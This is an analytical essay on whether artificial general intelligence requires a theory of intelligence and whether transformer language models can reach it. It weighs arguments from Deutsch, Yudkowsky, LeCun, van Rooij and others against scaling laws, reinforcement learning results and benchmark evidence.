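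In September 2025 Deutsch discussed a possible test for AGI with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that had worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence, according to Windows Central. He still denies that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as primarily choosing motivations.

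Deutsch still concedes a good deal by agreeing with Altman. A GPT-8 would presumably be built with much the same methods as its predecessors, none of which began with a theory of how explanations are created. If it passed the test, the philosophical advance that Deutsch called a prerequisite would have been unnecessary. No system has passed yet, and the theorems AI systems have proved mostly answered questions that people had asked.

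Deutsch's approach has not yet led to a design. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) also uses the ideas of conjecture and criticism to argue that AGI is held back by a lack of theory, not of data. It sensibly argues that a definition of general intelligence shouldn't refer to current human tasks, because prehistoric people were generally intelligent and did none of them. But it does not propose a theory of its own. Its stated aim is to provide definitions and formal tools for a future one.

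Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, instead lists 23 constraints that AGI must satisfy, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that because no constraint reduces to another, no single advance in architecture can produce AGI. That doesn't follow. Economics doesn't reduce to biology, yet a single process, natural selection, produced the animals that trade and make laws.

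### Yudkowsky on building without understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for his warnings that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave an early statement of the practical claim. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, considered five popular plans for building AI:

- run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
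- enter an enormous number of common-sense facts
- copy a human brain neuron by neuron
- evolve an AI by simulated natural selection

Each plan lets its supporters avoid explaining how intelligence works. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually succeed, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He saw no good reason for hope in the other plans. In his view, supporters of neural networks couldn't trace the steps from their networks to intelligence any better than medieval alchemists could say why a recipe should produce gold, and the alchemists had no right to expect that it would. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became easier and they could tell what was possible.

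The economist Robin Hanson doubted that insight would help so much. He replied that some systems are a mass of details, and that anyone who relies on future insights has to ask how many are needed and how often they come. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them soon. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. He thought an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows.

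Language models don't fully match either man's expectations. As Hanson expected, they have a vast amount of human knowledge, but they learn it from text, through a fairly simple architecture and a general training method. They have also acquired many abilities that nobody could have explained step by step beforehand. A commenter on *Seq Rerun: Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, had already objected that "You can build things you don't understand", and gave machine learning as the example.

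Readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky was predicting that neural networks would fail or only criticising the reasons people gave for trusting them. He now agrees that developers got this far without a theory. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), a page on the companion website to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes AI's recent progress to finding ways to "grow" AIs. Developers write the training program, but nobody can tell from the resulting weights how the model works. Attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends.

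A weaker form of the practical claim still holds. By the rough estimates given earlier, the largest training runs use perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a human childhood, and a good theory might remove much of that excess. But developers could pay for the extra computation, so needing it did not stop them from building their current systems.

### Building AGI and building it safely

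In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also argued that even if someone built an AI without understanding it, they couldn't predict that the outcome would be good. Language models have not weakened this argument, and it is now his main reason for wanting a theory. The companion website calls it "an extremely bad idea" to scale something like ChatGPT to superintelligence, because nobody understands such systems well enough to control the result.

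Yudkowsky and Soares think a science of intelligence is possible, although humanity is nowhere near having one. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes can also design nuclear reactors, which suggests there is some general principle for scientists to find. Researchers already have exact answers to some questions that once seemed purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Programmers wrote the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, so researchers also fully understand at least one machine that surpassed people in a narrow field.

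Engineers can know how to make something work long before they know how to make it safe. More than 150 years after Newcomen's first steam engine, boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed over 1,100 people. Evidence that developers can build capable AI without a theory doesn't show that they can make it safe without one. It makes the safety argument more urgent, because developers could build a dangerous system before anyone has the theory.

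### The charge of alchemy

Machine learning researchers have had a similar argument among themselves. In December 2017, at the field's largest conference, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a ten-year-old paper and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemy had produced useful things such as dyes, medicines and better glass. But alchemists also believed they could turn lead into gold, and Rahimi did not want systems for healthcare or public debate to rest on that kind of knowledge. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would show why a technique works.

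One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular method that rescales the numbers passing between layers during training. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. In 2018 researchers at MIT added noise that made those distributions unstable again, and the networks trained about as well as before, so the inventors' explanation was probably wrong even though the method worked.

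Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, publicly disagreed with Rahimi. He argued that useful inventions, such as the telescope and the steam engine, have usually come before the theory that explains them. He also warned that demanding theory can do harm. In his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because they had no mathematical guarantee that training would find a good solution.

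Rahimi and LeCun were discussing how to do good engineering, and the theory they meant was a science of trained networks, not a theory of intelligence. Rahimi could be right that better experiments would save effort and prevent failures even if AGI needs no theory. LeCun's historical examples show that practice can come before explanation, but in none of them did people reach a goal they could not yet define.

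### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and five co-authors went further in 2024, offering a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They assumed for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so that a human-like program could exist, and asked how hard it would be to find.

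Their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, concerns situations and behaviours. In each situation *s*, some set of behaviours *Bₛ*, out of all possible behaviours *B*, counts as human-like. An engineer can draw as many error-free examples as time allows from a distribution *D* of situations paired with behaviours, and can use any learning method. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, for which

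Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. For example, if a quarter of possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The second term, ε, is a small margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too fast. The program therefore only has to do noticeably better than chance.

The proof shows that an efficient method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable:

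1. Take a set of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program answers all of them correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would give efficient solutions to thousands of other problems that have resisted every attempt.
2. Treat the questions as situations and the correct answers as human-like behaviour, and give examples to the supposed learning method.
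3. Test the program it returns on new questions. If a perfect short program exists, the result will beat chance. If none exists, it can't.
4. The test therefore solves the NP-hard problem. If no efficient method can do that, no efficient method can solve AI-by-Learning either.

"Efficient" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, *n*. When *n* is 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for *n*³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

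The main published objection, made in Michael Guerzhoy's 2024 paper *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, is that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution *D*. The argument needs a learning method that works for every *D*, including artificial ones that resemble nothing people do, while an engineer only needs one that works for the distribution people actually produce. According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and considering the biases of a particular learning system, which make some patterns easier for it to learn than others.

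Worst-case results are often a poor guide to the cases that matter in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three units is NP-complete, which makes it intractable in the worst case under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. Developers can now train networks with billions of weights because they need good solutions for real data, not perfect ones for every possible data set.

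A defender of the proof could reply that anyone who thinks human behaviour is an easy case should explain why, and that a good explanation would amount to a theory of human thought. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but a learning system can exploit a regularity that nobody has identified. Children, for example, learn to talk without a theory of why their language is learnable. The theorem is also about behaving like a person, and a system could meet most definitions of AGI by doing the same tasks differently.

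### Landgrebe and Smith on impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody can ever supply the missing theory of intelligence. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms, they argue, implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour these systems generate, however fast the computer.

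The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players rises by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, so their money is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. If players start with $100, the average across all possible outcomes after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

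Machine learning relies on averages too. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but that average reliably predicts future error only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any past distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

But a model can work without a guarantee, and some non-ergodic processes are easy to model: a few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument depends mostly on the claim that such systems can't be modelled. They also say that human brains respond well to new situations "without any preparation". If so, some physical systems can cope with a non-ergodic world without a mathematical model of it, and engineers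 might build another such system.

The essay answers two objections. The theoretical one is that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can simulate any physical system. This is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the same universality from which Deutsch infers that AGI must be possible. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
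- A simulation would need the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus their surroundings, and nobody could measure these.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment.

The second reply is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't apply to building something that does the same tasks by other means, which is what most AI developers are attempting. The third reply's standard is too high, since people can't predict an open environment either. A perfect simulation of a person's brain would respond to surprises as well as that person does, which would be enough for AGI.

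The other objection is that AI systems keep scoring higher on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith respond that many of these tests are unsound. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after it examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because these had been in their training data. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built partly from private code, when it was released.

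Among these flaws, leaked answers make models look better than they are, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct programs, which makes models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith concede that poor tests weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible. They predict that machines will fail if researchers keep renewing the tests with material absent from training. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against that prediction, although those games, unlike real life, have fixed rules.

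In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) makes the narrower claim that AGI can't emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale. Bui bases part of the argument on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. The thought experiment is about whether a machine understands and sets no limit on what a machine can do, so it doesn't apply to definitions of AGI based on ability.

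### What current systems can settle

Current systems are most relevant to the practical claim. Developers did not need a theory of intelligence first to build language models that translate, program and do many other things well. It will take further experiments to find out whether the same methods can supply the abilities that language models still lack.

They also undermine one premise of the conceptual claim, that programmers must understand an ability before they can give it to a machine. They can't yet refute its conclusion, because Deutsch means an ability to choose problems and explain the world that no system has clearly shown.

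No AI system can refute a theorem, so the proof by van Rooij and colleagues would hold even if someone built AGI. But researchers can use current systems to test whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases. The proof requires a system to match human behaviour only slightly better than chance, and language models easily do this in written conversation.

Only an actual AGI could refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim, and no number of failures could prove it, because it covers every machine anyone will ever build. Researchers can still use present systems to test particular limits that Landgrebe and Smith infer from it. For example, the two say that no program can reproduce the human capacity for dialogue, but that already looks doubtful now that people hold long conversations with language models every day.

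## The case that transformers can reach AGI

The strong version of the claim that transformers can reach AGI is that a transformer that predicts text will get there if developers make it large enough and train it on enough data. Most defenders now hold a broader version, in which the architecture is good enough but also needs reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, tools and some form of memory.

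Greg Brockman of OpenAI defended the broader version in a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". But he said progress is "no longer just about the model". It also depends on the harness, the program around the model. OpenAI has stopped offering video generation because its video models belong to a different technical branch from its text models, and it lacks the computing power to pursue both. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models.

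He also said that in deep learning almost any mathematically sound idea gives fairly good results. If that is true, OpenAI's successes are evidence for large neural networks in general, and weaker evidence that the transformer is the right architecture.

Recent history is evidence against the strong version of this case, that transformers need only scale to reach AGI. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some researchers already felt that AGI would need something more. Reasoning models and tool use have arrived since, and developers who had relied only on scale since 2023 would have missed both. The post also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who divides his lab's effort equally between scaling and innovation and expects AGI to need both.

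### What scaling laws predict

Scale still does a great deal, and researchers can measure how much. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to each model's loss, which is the average penalty per token described earlier:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

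The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and two larger models. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token.

| Weights | Tokens | Computation | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
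| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 | 17.3% |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the weights and ten times the data take about 100 times the computation. This lowers the loss by about 6% and halves the part of it above E. Another hundredfold increase in computation, divided the same way, halves that part again. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text, and this second increase would use nearly half of them.

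The constants are less precise than they look. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed DeepMind's data in 2024 and found a better fit with E at about 1.82. With their constants, the first tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. But the curve's general shape has proved reliable. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

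### What a lower loss buys

The formula does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by following a long argument, and a larger model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045. That is less than 4% of the improvement in the table's first step, although the model has gained an important ability. Memorising rare surnames could reduce the loss by the same amount.

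Test scores can also hide steady progress. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets a whole ten-digit answer right only 0.6% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets 60% of the answers right. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. This helps explain the jumps, but forecasting them still requires knowing how quickly the accuracy of each step will rise.

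Defenders of scaling reply that prediction requires understanding, because a model can reliably predict the last line of a proof only if it can follow the proof. This is a good reason to expect that training a model to predict text will give it some reasoning ability. It doesn't show that the model will acquire all the abilities people have, particularly those that leave few traces in text.

### Rewards for correct answers

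Critics say language models only imitate, because a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them. The defenders' main answer is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a correct proof whether or not any person would have written it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with a model called R1-Zero that rewarding correct answers can make a pretrained model much better at mathematics. Its researchers rewarded the model for correct final answers in a required format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. It also began to write much longer chains of thought, although the researchers had not rewarded length.

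DeepSeek's method compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The scores determine how strongly training favours or discourages each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

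Because reinforcement learning depends on occasional success, it may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found evidence for this objection by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem. The original models eventually solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. But greater reliability can lead to new abilities. Once a model usually solves problems that it used to solve once in a thousand attempts, developers can train it on harder ones that it would almost never have solved before.

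Longer reasoning is another way to use computing power. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in the same competition with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI let it reason for longer. Written reasoning also weakens the objection that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute. Theorists have proved that some transformers with unlimited written workspace could in principle carry out any computation.

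Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks reinforcement learning is following the same pattern as pretraining. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, plentiful and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. He gave about a 90% chance that within ten years a data centre would hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Much of his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The argument from reinforcement learning is weakest for such work, because developers have no automatic way to reward success.

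### Predictions that failed

Defenders also point out that critics have repeatedly named abilities that language models would not reach, and that models have then reached them.

For example, Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. In a 2022 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed that they would not. The following year, GPT-4 could add two and one, as Alexander (2026) points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

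In January 2022, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions about this kind of physical common sense.

Language models took longer to learn to plan. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues argued in February 2024 that language models could not plan by themselves, even in simple puzzles about stacking blocks. That September, his group found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of their standard block puzzles. It solved only 53% when the researchers disguised the puzzles with unfamiliar words, and about 24% of puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

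Alexander concludes that each generation of models will be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument for placing that point "just before the AI reaches human level" or anywhere else in particular. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that models are about to stall, but it doesn't show that progress will continue past human level.

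A simple calculation shows how much past failures can support. Suppose that critics have named *k* limits and models have passed all of them. If we start with no idea how often such limits hold, and if future limits are no harder than past ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of passing the next *m* as

(k + 1)/(k + m + 1)

After ten failed predictions, the chance that the next will fail is 11/12, or 92%. But if AGI requires models to pass ten more limits, the chance that they will pass them all is 11/21, or 52%. Even 52% is probably too high, since the abilities still missing are the ones models have gone longest without acquiring. The record is also selective, because people remember the predictions that failed, while defenders give less attention to GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in the psychometric test described earlier.

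The three examples have weaknesses. Once a critic publishes a question, the answer may appear in later training data, so a correct answer shows little about whether the model can answer similar questions. The planning result supports only the broader version of the case for transformers, because o1 used reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as scale. Kambhampati's group classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and could say that their claim about ordinary language models was correct.

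Alexander adds that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills. He also says that an internal OpenAI model solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the flow of fluids. Such broad improvement is evidence for the transformer, because a collection of separate tricks would not improve together so readily. However, newer models usually have more data, more computation and better training, so many of their scores would rise together even if some abilities required something that all the models lack.

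### What OpenAI says it has reached

In August 2026 Sam Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", an important ability but a much narrower one than the charter describes.

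A week later, at Astra's launch, reporters asked Brockman whether his belief that OpenAI had reached AGI was a formal declaration. He replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's remarks are not evidence of how much of most people's paid work Astra can do, which is what the charter's definition of AGI depends on.

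OpenAI's leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so their confidence deserves some weight. But they also have a product to sell, and eWeek reports that the company is preparing for a possible public share offering by 2027. Its spending is better evidence of what it expects than its public statements. Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining. Axios reports that the company then built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI evidently still expects larger training runs to improve its models, although this shows only what it believes.

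### If transformers are not enough

Alexander also argues that AGI could arrive soon even if transformers fall short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he expects it to still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. On that view, the new paradigm would replace only the latest in a long line of inventions.

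To estimate when a successor might appear, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common form of the rule, the chance that a paradigm of age *a* will be overtaken within *t* years is

t/(a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within nine years is 9/18, or 50%. Within three years it is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance within five years is about 25%. He notes that many people who think language models are sufficient expect AGI to take about five years anyway.

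The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years. Alexander expects it sooner than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown rapidly and AI systems will increasingly help them. But such an advance might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such advances would be enough for AGI, the chance of getting a suitable one within three years falls from 25% to about 13%.

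Alexander expects little delay once someone discovers a new design. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and laboratories already have the computers to train a new design at full size. If language models stopped improving, he thinks laboratories would spend a few confused months testing proposals they already have, and progress would then continue at its old rate. But he also says laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. Few of those proposals would therefore have been seriously tested when language models stopped improving, which makes a delay of only a few months less likely.

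## The case that transformers cannot reach AGI

Most people who say that transformers can't reach AGI object to how the models are trained or used, not to the architecture. Some object to next-token prediction, some to text as the source of data, and some to current practices, such as keeping a model's weights fixed after training. Developers could change any of these and keep the architecture, so they would have to replace it only if the architecture itself were flawed.

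Yann LeCun is the best-known critic. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to start a company called AMI, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", as he told a Google executive in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In September 2026 he advised a conference of computer vision researchers to stop working on language models, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese version of the speech.

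### Errors that compound

LeCun's most quoted argument concerns the way language models write, one token after another:

1. Each new token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token and doesn't depend on earlier tokens.
3. Text that has left the set of acceptable answers never returns to it.
4. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is acceptable is therefore (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows.

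| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Training can reduce *e* but can't make it zero. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun concludes that language models must stop being autoregressive, which means producing each token from the ones before it. His objection is to autoregressive generation, not to the transformer. Some language models already fill in many tokens at once and then revise them, and most of those are also transformers.

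The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also questions whether errors are permanent, and suggests an alternative in which text that has gone wrong has some probability *r* of recovering at each step. The chance of being on track then settles at

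*r*/(*e* + *r*)

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is 91%, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements.

Reasoning models provide some evidence that transformers can recover from mistakes. o1 became more accurate when it reasoned for longer, but its accuracy would have fallen if every extra token were another chance to make an irreversible mistake. DeepSeek's researchers also saw R1-Zero stop in the middle of a solution, identify a mistake and start again.

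A surrounding program can also catch errors. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They asked for each move separately and sampled answers until one was several votes ahead of the others. Suppose that a single answer is wrong 0.2% of the time. A million moves in a row would then almost certainly include an error. If the program waits until one answer leads by three votes, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong move falls to about

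(0.002/0.998)³ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹

and the chance of completing the whole puzzle rises to about 99%. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could organise such work by itself.

LeCun's formula fits ordinary agent work better. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of task length. On that model, an agent that finishes half of all ten-hour tasks would finish 6% of forty-hour tasks, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes.

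But the rate of failure keeps falling. METR found that the task length at which agents succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for the best model of early 2025, and to more than ten hours a year later. Long tasks are still harder than short ones, but the formula sets no limit on this improvement.

### Why LeCun wants a world model

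LeCun's other main argument doesn't depend on compounding errors. It is about world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action:

1. To act well in an unfamiliar situation, a system must predict the results of possible actions and search for a sequence that reaches its goal. It therefore needs a world model.
2. Most of what people know about the physical world isn't in text. Infants learn about gravity and solid objects by watching, before they can talk.
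3. Learning to predict raw video doesn't work well either, because most details of the next frame are unpredictable.
4. A system must therefore learn from sensory data to predict an abstract description of the world that leaves those details out, and must use its predictions to plan.

These premises are objections to current practice (answering without enough search), to text as data, and to training models to predict every detail, not to the transformer itself.

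LeCun often supports the premise about text by comparing amounts of data. In 2024 he estimated that a language model learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second the optic nerves would have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes, more than fifty times as much. By September 2026 he had raised his estimate for text to about 10¹⁴ bytes and lowered the rate for vision to 2 megabytes a second, which over 16,000 hours also gives about 10¹⁴ bytes. (雷峰网 prints 60,000 hours, but four years is only about 35,000 hours.) On these newer figures, the child has received little more data than the model.

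Byte counts are a poor measure of useful information, since one video frame is usually almost identical to the next. People born blind receive no visual data and still develop normal intelligence, although they have touch and hearing.

LeCun's better argument about text is that people seldom write down what everyone already knows. Fridman replied that this knowledge still leaves traces in what people write. Jokes about someone knocking over a cup, he suggested, reveal something about gravity. Language models have since learned much of the simple physical common sense that LeCun expected them to miss, including his example of the object on a moving table. A Straits Times columnist judges them "far more grounded than critics expected" in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026). Their progress doesn't show that text can teach a robot how hard to grip an egg.

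Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) object more broadly in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of words, in which a model follows patterns in language without representing anything about the world. They say search tools and external memory make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

But anything that produces one symbol at a time, including a person typing, can be described as a walk through a graph, so that description alone doesn't limit what a system can do. There is also evidence that a network can learn about the thing a text describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered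 that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new one. Othello is far simpler than the physical world, but the result contradicts the claim that such models can only track patterns in text.

Developers also now train leading models on images and sound. LeCun accepts that developers can cut pictures into pieces and treat the pieces like words, but says that this "doesn't work that well". A model can give a probability to each of 100,000 possible tokens, but nobody can compute a useful distribution over all possible video frames. His best evidence is that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher at the first attempt, and no robot can. This evidence matters less under the several definitions of AGI that cover only work done on a computer.

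LeCun acknowledges that some systems now plan by generating many answers and choosing the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He would rather search among abstract representations, where a system can use calculus to find which small change would improve a plan. That might well be more efficient, but searching through text might still reach the same answers with more computation.

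### How joint-embedding prediction works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A version for controlling a robot works as follows:

1. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns the current camera image *o*ₖ into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. A second network, the predictor *P*, takes this embedding and an action *a*ₖ, and predicts the embedding of the next image.
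3. During training, a program compares the prediction with the encoder's embedding of the image that actually came next, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.
4. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then imagines many sequences of actions, feeding each prediction back into the predictor, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal.
5. The robot performs the first action or two, takes a new picture and plans again.

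*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the training penalty, averaged over the data, as

‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₖ), *a*ₖ) − *E*(*o*ₖ₊₁)‖² + λ*R*(*E*)

where the separate encoding of the action is left out for simplicity. The first term is the prediction error. On its own it would allow a useless solution known as collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding and the predictor is always right. The second term prevents this by penalising embeddings that don't vary enough, and λ sets its weight.

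For example, suppose the goal has the embedding (3, 2). If the system predicts that one plan leads to (3, 1) and another to (1, 2), the total differences from the goal are 1 and 2, so it chooses the first plan. Planning this way is faster because the system doesn't have to draw the scene. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one JEPA model planned each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated the pixels.

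Litman (2026) notes in *The Annotated JEPA* that models can waste effort predicting irrelevant detail in images and video, but that this problem doesn't arise in the same way for text. The case for JEPA is therefore stronger against predicting pixels than against predicting words.

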